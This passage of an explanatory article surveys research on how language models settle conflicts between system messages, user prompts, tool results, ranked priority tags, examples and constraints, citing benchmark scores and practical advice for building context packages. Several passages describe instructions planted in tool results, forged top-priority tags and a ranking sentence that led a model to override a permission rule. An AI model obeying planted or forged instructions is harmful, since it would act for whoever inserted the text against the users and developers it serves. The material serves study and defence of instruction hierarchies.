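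On average, models followed the system message 84.6% of the time and put the user's request over the tool's text 69.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best overall, with 98.3% and 97.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. At the low end, Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. A good score on one kind of conflict did not ensure a good score on the other; Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2%. Companies have since released newer models, but the scores above already suggest the 2025 results are out of date for the best commercial systems, though weaker models still have much the same problem.

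Compliance also depended on how the system message stated its rule. Models followed a plain rule 78.3% of the time. When the message also told them to ignore attempts to override the rule, compliance rose to 93.2%. It fell to 85.0% when the message further prescribed the exact refusal, partly because models then had to use that wording as well as follow the rule to pass.

Average compliance with the system message was slightly lower when a user's request conflicted with a rule indirectly (83.1%) than when it challenged the rule openly (85.8%). For example, if the system message forbade the word "example", an indirect request might ask for "a couple of examples" without mentioning the ban. Conflicts in a package are usually indirect. An employee who asks for a side-by-side comparison of prices may not know that the requirements forbid tables.

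Models most readily followed instructions in tool results when they concerned the form of the response. On average, models resisted instructions to change the response's language 45.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for instructions to close someone else's support ticket. A plausible reason is that formatting requests look harmless. This weakness is minor for a security team, but it matters more for a governing document, since much of such a document consists of requests about length, layout and language.

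### What happens inside the model

A model may follow the wrong instruction because it failed to detect a conflict, or because it detected the conflict and resolved it wrongly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for signs of the second failure in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, at the last token before its answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers which instruction the model would follow.

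The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of that accuracy is easy to reach because some constraints nearly always win. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, their arrangement and the style of the two messages reached 0.80. The remaining 17 points come from information in the activations that those features don't capture. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did about as well.

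The outcome is therefore largely settled before the model writes its first word. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe this as a readable arbitration signal that can coexist with obedience to the user. But the probe predicts which instruction the model will follow, and a model could carry that information without representing which one it should follow.

In their next experiment, they averaged the directions that four probes had found, one for each of four conflicts, and added the result to the model's activations as it wrote. This technique, known as steering, raised obedience to the system message from 0.132 to 0.530, excluding garbled responses. Obedience rose above 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of conflict and arrangement but stayed near zero in the other two. Steering with the type of direction that had best separated the outcomes raised obedience to only 0.156, so a signal that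 predicts the outcome does not necessarily produce it. The evidence that steering can control the outcome comes from one model and four conflicts about form, such as JSON versus plain text.

Zeng and colleagues got larger effects with a different intervention. Their method finds the parts of the network where the lower-priority text influences the first word of the answer more than the higher-priority text does. It then strengthens the stored representation of the higher-priority text and weakens that of the lower-priority text. On the *Control Illusion* prompts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience from 6.8% to 83.5%, and the 70B version reached 92.0% in one setting.

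Their method also works on two passages in the same message. When Zeng and colleagues used it to favour the intern over the chief executive, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the chief executive's instruction fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The method only has to be told which passage takes priority, so in principle it could enforce Calboreanu's ranking as easily as the official one. But it requires access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have, and someone would first have to mark the two conflicting passages.

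### Where the governing document ends up

The trained order and the package order rank documents differently because they are meant to protect against different people. OpenAI ranks attachments and tool results last because anyone may have written them. Calboreanu ranks the governing document first because he assumes that the user chose it and that the typed prompt may be carelessly written. Both assumptions are reasonable and can be true of the same file.

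The table shows whether the customer's 15 pages or the employee's 5 would apply to the proposal under the Model Spec if only authority level and order were considered.

| How the requirements reach the model | Their authority | Which length wins |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message | Developer | 15 pages |
| Plain text in an earlier user message | User | 5 pages, because the prompt is later |
| Plain text in the same message as the prompt | User, or none if the model treats it as quoted | Unclear, or 5 pages |
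| Attachment or tool result | None | 5 pages |
| Attachment that the prompt says to follow | Borrowed from the user | Unclear, unless the prompt ranks the two |

Only the developer message reliably produces Calboreanu's result. Pasted text may or may not produce it, because OpenAI wants the model to infer where outside material begins and ends, even when the user omits quotation marks.

The same rules apply to Calboreanu's plans. A plan that the model drafts in a conversation is one of its own earlier messages, which also have no authority. The plan becomes binding when the user tells the model to carry it out.

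A document without authority can still influence the result. The sentence "Proposals must be 15 pages" is both an instruction and a fact about the customer. The employee presumably wants a proposal the customer will accept, and the Model Spec tells the model to consider that kind of implicit goal, look for unstated conflicts, and ask when the user may have made a mistake. A model that did this well might write 15 pages, or point out the discrepancy before writing anything. But no rule requires it to follow the document, and if the employee knows about the requirement and insists on 5 pages anyway, the employee's instruction takes priority under the trained order.

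A user who wants the model to follow the package order can write, for example, "Follow the attached requirements, even where they conflict with what I say here." This instruction uses the prompt's authority to rank the document above the rest of the prompt. In Calboreanu's ordering, by contrast, the Authority's priority does not depend on the Metadata.

*IH-Benchmark* does not show whether models honour such a sentence. McCauley and colleagues distinguish content that a user supplies for a task from content that a higher-priority instruction has authorised to govern the task, and they test only the first kind. A model passes by ignoring the instructions it finds in a tool's text. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score suggests that it resists planted instructions, and also that such a model won't obey a requirements document just because the document is in a folder. A weaker model might follow the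 same document's formatting rules without any permission, but it would follow a stranger's instructions just as readily.

A company that builds its own proposal tool can avoid the problem by putting the customer's requirements document in the developer message. But then every line of the document has the developer's authority, including any line that the company hasn't read. OpenAI advises developers to keep untrusted text in marked blocks for this reason. It is safer for someone at the company to read the document, copy the binding requirements into the developer message, and attach the original as reference material. The page count then outranks the typed prompt without giving the same authority to an instruction buried in an appendix.

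## Authority written into the text as ranks

Most people who assemble a context package can't send a developer message. They type into a chat window and attach files, so any ranking they want has to be written into the text. The most direct evidence on whether models can apply such a ranking comes from a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026 for their approach, the Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy (ManyIH).

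### Tags and a rule for reading them

A ManyIH prompt begins with a rule: follow as many instructions as possible, and where two conflict, follow the one with the lower number. Each ranked instruction then sits between an opening and a closing privilege tag that carries its number. In symbols, the prompt is

M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(Iₙ, vₙ)

where M is the rule, f wraps an instruction I in a tag with the value v, and ∘ joins pieces of text.

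The tags can be ordinal or scalar. Ordinal tags use the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the instruction with the lowest number takes priority. Scalar tags can use any numbers, and the instruction with the highest takes priority. Scalar tags are more convenient for a program that adds instructions as it runs, because it can place a new instruction between two tagged 61 and 82 without renumbering the others.

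Zhang and colleagues assume that trusted software would assign each instruction's value based on its source. In the benchmark, they assign the values at random and shuffle them, so a model can't do well by favouring whichever instruction comes last or sounds most official.

One of their published tasks asks for a Python function that computes the nth hexagonal number, with twelve style rules. Three of the rules concern the licence notice in the file:

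| Order in the prompt | Rule | Ordinal tag | Scalar tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Include the Apache 2.0 notice | 2 | 91 |
| Second | Include the MIT notice | 1 | 100 |
| Third | Include no licence notice | 10 | 19 |

The MIT notice is correct under both versions. A model that favoured the earliest rule would include the Apache notice, and one that favoured the latest would leave the notice out.

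The same task has four rules about the length of variable names. Names must have at least three characters (rank 3), at least five (rank 5), exactly one (rank 8), or at most two (rank 11). The first two are compatible, so both apply, and every name needs at least five characters. A model that followed only the highest-ranked rule might use a three-letter name and fail.

### What the scores count

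The benchmark has 853 tasks. Half are coding tasks like this one, with up to 12 levels. The other half add conflicts to the prompts of 46 real AI agents, with up to 7 levels. In one of these, a therapist agent's original prompt includes an instruction to share relatable experiences of breakups (rank 3). The benchmark adds an instruction to share only stories about conflicts at work (rank 2) and another, which overrides both, never to share personal stories (rank 1).

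A response passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and any code in it must also work. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Coding tasks, ordinal tags | All tasks, ordinal tags | All tasks, scalar tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.0% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 33.2% | 28.8% |
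| Grok 4.20 | 54.1% | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.4% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

With ordinal tags, the default, Gemini scored highest, at 42.7%. That is much lower than good models score on tests with two message roles, but the scoring accounts for some of the gap. GPT-5.4 satisfied all six winning style rules in 67.9% of the coding tasks. If it had the same independent chance of satisfying each rule, that chance would be about 94%.

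In the other half of the benchmark, a response has to satisfy 12.8 instructions on average, but a task has only 2.3 conflict groups. About ten of the instructions therefore don't conflict with any others, and a model can fail by missing one of them even if it applies every rank correctly. Gemini's two ordinal scores imply that it passed only about 26% of these tasks, but it is unclear how many of its failures came from applying the ranks incorrectly.

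Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score of at least about 80% is attainable, based on a person's review of 100 of the benchmark's model-written instructions. The automatic check matched the instruction in 81 cases, was unclear in 11 and was wrong in 8. The estimate is rough because a task may depend on more than one such check. If errors were independent, two checks would both be sound about 66% of the time. However, many of the flawed checks would still grade most responses correctly, and the coding tasks use checks that the researchers wrote by hand.

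The project page, JHU CLSP's *ManyIH-Bench*, covers the ten models in the original comparison. A later version of the paper adds coding results for three newer models, none of which beat GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored 53.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 50.4%. The results are weak evidence of a decline, because with 427 coding tasks each score has a margin of error of almost five points, and two of the new models ran at a different sampling setting. They do suggest that general progress between these releases brought little improvement at reading ranks.

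### More levels, more conflicts

A low score could simply mean that a model has trouble following six style rules at once. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning rules.

| Levels | Rules in the prompt | Conflicting pairs, on average | Winning rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.8 | 6 |

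Six models lost between 6.8 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) points of accuracy from the easiest version to the hardest. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next.

Adding conflicting rules lowered Sonnet's score by 24 points to 39.1%, which implies a score of about 63% on the version with no conflicts. So it failed more than a third of the tasks even when there was nothing for the ranks to resolve.

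The number of levels and the number of conflicts rise together in this experiment, so it can't show which one worsens performance. The version with six levels has no conflicts. A package with only five roles can still contain many conflicts, because two long documents at two different ranks can contradict each other in a dozen places.

### Reasoning effort and notation

Developers can set how much reasoning many models write out before they answer. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at the high setting. Evidently the model can't reliably sort out the ranks while it is writing the code.

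The two Claude models did worse at the low reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off, then recovered at higher settings. With reasoning off, they worked through each conflict in the visible answer before writing any code, but at the low setting they stopped doing so. A user who can't change the setting could ask the model to list the conflicts and which instruction wins each one before it starts. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better result. Qwen3.5-397B typically produced about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, much of it rechecking, and scored 41.0%, while GPT-5.4 needed about 1,000.

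Switching from ordinal to scalar tags changed scores on the coding tasks, even though both kinds of tag express the same order. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, and raised Sonnet's by 2.3 and Qwen3.5-122B's by 5.9. Qwen's code passed the functional tests far more often under scalar tags, but its compliance with the style rules fell slightly, so its gain didn't come from following the ranks better.

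Zhang and colleagues also moved each scalar value up or down by as much as 3 while keeping the order intact, so a tag of 91 might become 93. Average scores changed by less than five points, but 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks and 8.0% of Opus's switched between pass and fail. Some of these might have switched even if the researchers had rerun the same prompt, because models don't always repeat their answers. The result is still a reason to test a package more than once before trusting its ranking.

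### Wording the rule

A package may state its ranking in a sentence or two at the top, without tags. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compares three wordings of such a rule in a system message. The vague version only names the principle, as in "Respect the instruction hierarchy." The explicit version tells the model to follow the higher-priority instruction in a conflict and ignore the lower one. The fallback version adds what to do when the model can't resolve the conflict, such as asking for clarification.

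They wrote seven other kinds of system prompt in the same three forms, including some that put refusal or clarification first. They tested them on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a judge model sorted the 2.4 million responses into six kinds of behaviour. Hierarchy preservation, one of the six, made up 9.12% of responses under the prompts about hierarchy, compared with 1.32% under the other prompts.

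The 9.12% figure measures how often models talked about priority, not how often they obeyed. The judge saw only the response, and could choose this label only if the response mentioned priorities, overrides or something similar. A model that followed the system message without comment would have counted as merely complying. Many of the requests also contained no conflict. Even as a measure of how often models talked about priority, the figure is uncertain, since the one person who checked 105 of the labels found no example of this behaviour.

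The comparison of vague, explicit and fallback wordings pools all eight kinds of prompt. Refusals rose from 14.5% to 16.5% to 17.4% as the wording became more detailed. To see whether this reflected better judgement, Gupta and Tanwisuth used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refused, F is the share of safe requests that it refused, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A model that refuses more of everything raises both terms. The values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. More detailed prompts made models more cautious without making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Whether models obey an explicit precedence rule more often than a vague one is still unknown.

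### Tests with fewer levels

Two studies used setups closer to a small context package. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 downloadable models tasks with short, incompatible instructions, such as different capitalisation styles for the same field name. In one experiment, each instruction carried a priority from 1 to 6, and the lower number took precedence.

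The smallest models followed the ranking in just over half of the replies that obeyed one of the competing instructions. Larger models did much better, especially with reasoning turned on, which raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 75.7% to 95.4%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 98.5%, but some of its replies followed none of the instructions, and counting those as failures lowers its score to 87.1%. By that stricter count, no model reliably kept even two levels in order 95% of the time.

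Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of one sentence ranking a skill file, which holds a developer's standard procedure for a task, above a stored memory of the user's preferences. In one of the 52 scenarios, the memory names an old server for deployments and the skill file names a new one. Pandey ran each scenario with no stated ranking, then with a sentence giving the skill file "absolute and total precedence". The table shows how often the model followed the skill file in each case.

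| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

Each figure comes from at most 39 runs, so the smaller changes may be noise, including the two declines for Llama-3.1-8B. The two stronger models clearly responded to the sentence and followed it far more consistently than one would expect from the ManyIH scores, although the memory still determined Llama-3.3-70B's format in 17% of cases.

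The largest change was in permission conflicts, where one source forbids an action that the other requires. For example, the memory might forbid changing a database without the user's approval while the skill file requires the change. In these conflicts, gpt-oss-20b usually held back without the ranking sentence but went ahead in 90% of runs with it. Over all the scenarios, the model stopped to ask the user 11 times with the sentence, down from 31 without it. The model followed the ranking as written, but someone who wrote it to settle which server to use might not have wanted it to override a safety rule.

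### Ranks in a five-role package

Calboreanu's package is easier than ManyIH in one important respect, since its ranks depend on where each instruction comes from, while ManyIH's are random. In one ManyIH task, the top-ranked instruction is for a coding agent to leave at least two edge cases unsolved. This conflicts with good coding practice, so a model may not follow it. A customer's page count would normally override an employee's passing wish, so a model might get that right from general knowledge, with the stated ranking as a reminder.

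The package is harder in other ways. ManyIH marks where most of the competing instructions begin and end, and gives each its own number. A file headed "Authority" may run to thirty pages, and the model has to pick out the instructions, remember which heading they came under and notice when one conflicts with something in another file. Geng and colleagues' labels, which pointed to particular sentences, suggest that this step matters a good deal. A user could tag only the few requirements most at risk, such as the 15 pages and the 8 subsections in the proposal.

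The order of the files can also affect which instructions a model follows. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message with no stated ranking, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. Putting the governing document at the top of a single message would therefore take advantage of this tendency, and it is consistent with Anthropic's advice to place long documents first. When the instructions were in separate messages, the tendency to follow the first was much weaker, and most of the Qwen models usually followed the later one.

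Laddha and colleagues also found some support for writing authority into the text. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first took precedence more often as labelled text in a user message than in the system message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points, depending on the model. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the software also puts tool descriptions in the system message, which changes the policy's position relative to them.

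Anyone who can add text to a package can forge a tag with the number 1, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this. They also keep message roles above the tags, so a user's top rank would apply only among the instructions in the user's own messages. A company that collects documents from outside would need to remove any tags already in them before adding its own.

The permission conflicts in Pandey's test point to a problem with the ranking itself. Suppose a Constraint forbids emailing clients after 5 p.m., but the governing document, which ranks higher as Authority, requires a reply to urgent messages at any hour. A model that applies the ranking correctly will email a client who sends an urgent message at night. To keep the prohibition, the user has to write it into the precedence rule as an exception, because moving it to Authority would only create a tie.

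## Exemplars that compete with instructions

An example in a context package can change what a model writes even if nobody has ranked it. Companies first train models to predict the next token in ordinary text, which often repeats itself, and then train them to follow instructions. An example therefore influences the output both through its assigned rank and as a pattern to continue, and the ranking controls only the first influence.

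### Why an example acts as an instruction

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the second influence directly in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the input to LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, the probability that the model would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even sequences of random words became likely after ten repetitions. In another test, they kept only two tokens the same from one sentence to the next and replaced the rest at random. The first token still made the second more likely, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

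Yan and colleagues traced language models' tendency to repeat patterns to their training data. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again, so a model that predicts such text well will pick up the same regularity. This tendency is useful when the repeated pattern is an answer format. On a multiple-choice test, a few examples made LLaMA-65B answer with a letter from A to D, even with the questions and options in those examples masked. But after a run of examples with the answer "True", the same model classed a sentence about falling revenue as positive.

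Earlier researchers had disagreed about what else models learn from examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave the examples random labels, and the scores of nearly all 12 models fell by no more than five points. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label, so positive reviews counted as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. One of OpenAI's largest models at the time followed the reversed labels, and its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Training a model on instructions made it less likely to follow reversed labels.

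These models are long obsolete, but the two results together explain why it is hard to limit a sample to one role. A model may copy only the sample's layout, or it may infer a rule from the sample that contradicts what the user said elsewhere.

### Instructions against scripted replies

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested an instruction against a conflicting pattern of varying length. The user first tells the model how to answer every question, for example with the word "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges with prewritten replies, in which the assistant appears to answer each question with "EU". Finally, the user asks one more question, which the model answers freely.

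They tested 13 models and 16 instructions. Five called for a fixed word or sentence, and eight called for a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies had translated it into French. The other three were follow-ups tested on fewer models. The table shows how often eight of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and how many scripted replies it took to bring the rate down to 50% or less.

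| Model | Fixed answers: followed | Replies to reach 50% | Tasks: followed | Replies to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
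| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should follow the instruction however many of those messages contradict it. With fixed answers, most models' scores had dropped to half or below by the third reply. Camassa and Shiller found no significant link between these scores and two general benchmarks, one on science questions and one on following instructions. However, thirteen models are too few to reveal anything but a strong link, and on the tasks, the instruction-following benchmark came close to predicting the results.

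On average, models followed instructions more often when the instructions agreed with their training. They followed an instruction to answer "I love being helpful" in 32% of conversations, and one to answer "I hate being helpful" in 18%. Instructions to make true statements about the shape of the earth also did better than instructions to make false ones, by ten percentage points. A few models account for most of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instructions that agreed with its training 87% of the time and the others 6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 followed both kinds at nearly the same rate. On tasks the effect was erratic, and Kimi K2 was much better at expressing a dislike of being helpful than a liking for it. The effect probably doesn't extend to a page limit, which doesn't agree with anything in particular in a model's training.

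The form of the answer also mattered. Camassa and Shiller suspected that one-word answers were easy to continue because they were all alike, and tested this on three models. When the instruction was to sort each question into science or humanities, which requires reading the question but still produces a single word, GPT-5.2 complied 17% of the time. When the instruction was to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or place, it complied 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Gemma-3 27B showed the same pattern more weakly. Llama 3.3 complied 93% of the time on the sorting task but only 51% and 73% on the writing tasks, so only two of the three models support the explanation.

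Reasoning before answering greatly increased compliance. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 57% to 92% on tasks. On fixed answers it rose to 64%, from a baseline that Camassa and Shiller report as 10% in one place and 17% in another. Hermes-4's compliance on fixed answers rose from 2% to 68%, but its written reasoning shows two ways the process can fail. In one conversation, after 43 French translations, the reasoning concluded that the user must have asked for Russian by mistake. In another, the reasoning identified the earlier replies as wrong and settled on "USA", but the model then answered "EU".

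The first of those failures is partly reasonable, because a user who has received 43 French translations without complaint may well want French. Camassa and Shiller therefore also told six models that the earlier replies were scripted and that the scripting would stop. Compliance rose in five of them, with the largest increase in Gemma-3 12B, from 14% to 54%. In Llama 3.3 it fell from 100% to 52%. They attribute this to the smaller number of trials, though 48 points is a large drop to explain by chance.

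Asking a model what it will do is less reliable than testing it. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of conversations, then followed it in 93%. Asking also raised GPT-5.2's compliance by 23 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

A package with one sample report is a much milder case than 50 identical replies. The package closest to the 50 replies has a dozen short, uniform samples, such as product descriptions or catalogue entries, and one sentence that asks for something different.

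### One sentence against a rule

A usage that contradicts a rule may not need any repetition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave a model a rule about the meaning of a word, such as reading "letter" as "mouse". They asked it to complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray" and recorded the probability of each word. Across 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 words, the rule raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

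Next they put one more sentence between the rule and the test, without saying what it was for. Its effect depended on how it related to the rule:

| Rule | Later sentence | Relation | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Reinforcing | Almost none |
| "Letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Competing | Reversed |
| "Mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Contradicting | Reversed |
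| "Mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Compatible | Weakened, but not reversed |

The second row is the most worrying for a context package, because the sentence is normal English that uses the old word for the thing the rule has renamed. Suppose the customer's requirements tell bidders to call themselves "the Supplier", but the sample proposal says "our team". If the result carried over, a single sentence of the sample could make the model stop following the rule.

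It is uncertain whether this carries over. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and gave it no chance to reason. They gave the model a rule about how to read a word but measured which word it would write. However, the pattern held across four rewordings of the rule on a subset of 56 pairs. The later sentences also had almost no effect without a rule before them, so the model was responding to the combination. It may have inferred a new meaning or simply become more likely to repeat a word it had just seen.

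### Correct examples that mislead

Examples can make the output worse even when they comply with every instruction, as Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They gave models 32 correctly labelled film reviews and asked them to label another. They then altered some of the example reviews and updated the labels to match. For instance, a positive review became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and its label was changed to negative.

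Every altered example was still correct, but when all 32 examples were altered, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, reduced accuracy much less. The models probably learned the reversal as part of the task and applied it to reviews that contained no "can't".

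Qiu and colleagues separate an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they define by comparing error rates:

usefulness of example i = R(D without i) − R(D)

Here D is the full set of examples and R is the error rate on the inputs the user cares about. A negative value means the model would do better without the example. The value depends on the other examples and on the task, so an example that helped in one package can hurt in another.

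The largest models in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, were almost unaffected by the altered reviews. On logic problems with distracting facts added to the examples, the stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their normal accuracy. Misleading examples therefore probably pose little danger to users of leading models in simple classification. The danger is harder to rule out in proposal writing, where a winning bid for a software contract may be a misleading example for a staff training bid and no one computes an error rate.

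### Where the examples go

The position of examples can matter as well as their content. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested the same block of five examples in four places: the start and end of the system message, and just before and just after the question in the user message. Across ten open models, the start of the system message usually worked best. On one test of general knowledge, placing the examples there improved accuracy by 18 points over using no examples. Placing them after the question changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

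The best position for the examples varied by model. Llama3 70B did far better on arithmetic problems with the examples after the question, and larger models were generally less sensitive to position. Moving examples from the user message to the system message also changes their message role, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being early from that of being in the system message. Comparing positions within the user message avoids this problem, and there the safer default is to put examples before the request.

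Qiu and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt any general rule about which example counts most. When they altered 28 of the 32 reviews, Llama-2-7B did worst with the altered reviews last, nearest the question, but Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them first.

### Earlier replies as examples

In a chat, the model's earlier replies stay in the context and become examples that the user didn't mean to add to the package. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for harm from this in 150 real conversations. A judge model flagged 14.3% of GPT-5.2's 729 replies as carrying over something unwanted from an earlier one. In the most common kind, which they call intent override, the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. One user asked for code that plotted data with a different method, and the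 model's new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

To test whether length alone caused the errors, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared, which shows that long context by itself didn't produce them. The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can't carry over a setting from code that is no longer there, and some of the problems might have disappeared in any second attempt. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own writing and apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text".

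A simpler remedy is to keep the information in earlier replies but remove the pattern they set. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and the judge model often preferred the answers that followed. Those answers were also about 25% shorter, because the models stopped repeating earlier content. This suggests that a user who rejects a draft for being too long should start a new conversation with the corrected instructions. Otherwise, the rejected draft remains in the context as the most recent example of the document.

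### Demonstrations and excerpts

The same words can have different effects depending on how the package presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a few examples of reckless advice, either as the assistant's own answers or as excerpts from third-party documents. One Gemini model's rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions was about 30 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as the assistant's own answers than when it appeared as excerpts. A question-and-answer layout made no difference if a label attributed the cases to someone else, because the effect depended on whether the text appeared as behaviour to continue.

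GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such gap, so the finding applies only to some models. The experiment also tested harmful conduct, which developers train models to avoid, so the result may not apply to harmless features such as a report's length. Still, it suggests that a user should say whether a file such as the capability statement is a pattern to follow or a source of facts.

### What this means for samples and limits

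The experiments add a practical objection to Calboreanu's ranking of Exemplar above Constraint. A ranking is most useful where it corrects a model's own tendency, and many models already tend to follow the pattern in the exemplars. Ranking exemplars first reinforces what often happens anyway, and leaves the constraint with only the one sentence that states it.

Strong reasoning models resist patterns well, as GPT-5.2 did on 92% of tasks, but they are also more likely to apply the stated ranking, which lets the sample override the limit. The order therefore works badly both with models that follow patterns and with models that resist them. Reversing the two ranks might not protect the limit, though none of these experiments tested a stated ranking between a sample and a limit. Even Authority's rank above Exemplar is less secure than it looks, because in Camassa and Shiller's conversations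 models often followed the scripted replies over the user's higher-ranked instruction.

It is more reliable to remove the conflict from the sample. Suppose the proposal has a section on past projects, with a Constraint that each entry must have at most 25 words and must not name the client. The Exemplar is an entry from an older bid:

> In 2024 we worked closely with Harwell County Council to replace its ageing permit system, moving 40,000 records into a new database over six months, and council staff were delighted with the result.

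This has 33 words and names the client. The quickest fix would be a firmer warning to keep to the limit whatever the sample looks like, but that leaves the pattern in place. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) reports that, in one system for drafting documents, rewording a prohibition never worked. Putting the illustrative text inside an example tag, with a statement that it was a shape to imitate and not text to copy, cut verbatim copying from 13 cases to none. A tag of this kind would help here with the wording, but not with the length, since a 33-word shape still has 33 words. The sample itself has to change:

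1. Check the sample against every stated limit. Here it fails on length and on the client's name.
2. Rewrite it until it passes: "In 2024 we replaced a county council's ageing permit system, moving 40,000 records into a new database in six months." This has 20 words and no name.
3. Add a second sample that differs wherever the real entries should differ: "A regional hospital cut its billing errors by a third after we rewrote the software that checks its invoices." The two now share their length and an unnamed client, but not their opening words.
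4. Put both in an example tag placed before the request, and state that they show length and tone, and that their facts belong to other projects.
5. Take the original entry out of the package, so that the model doesn't see a version that breaks the limit.

If the user rewrites the sample to follow the Constraint, the Exemplar and the Constraint no longer conflict, so their ranking doesn't matter. If the user can't edit the sample, for instance because the customer supplied it as a record of an earlier contract, the user can list the features worth copying, such as one sentence per project with the result at the end, and include the record as an excerpt for reference only.

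## Constraints and the limit on how many a model can keep

A package can be free of conflicts and still contain more constraints than a model will follow. Calboreanu's records suggest that writing constraints down helps, but each added rule is another one the model can break, and it may also make the other rules harder to follow.

### Per-rule compliance and perfect responses

Researchers use two measures of how well a model follows a set of rules. Per-rule compliance is the share of rules that responses satisfy, and the perfect-response rate is the share of responses that satisfy every rule. A model that satisfies exactly nine out of ten rules in every response has a per-rule compliance of 90% and a perfect-response rate of zero.

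Suppose a model keeps each of N rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, so that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. Then:

perfect-response rate = pᴺ

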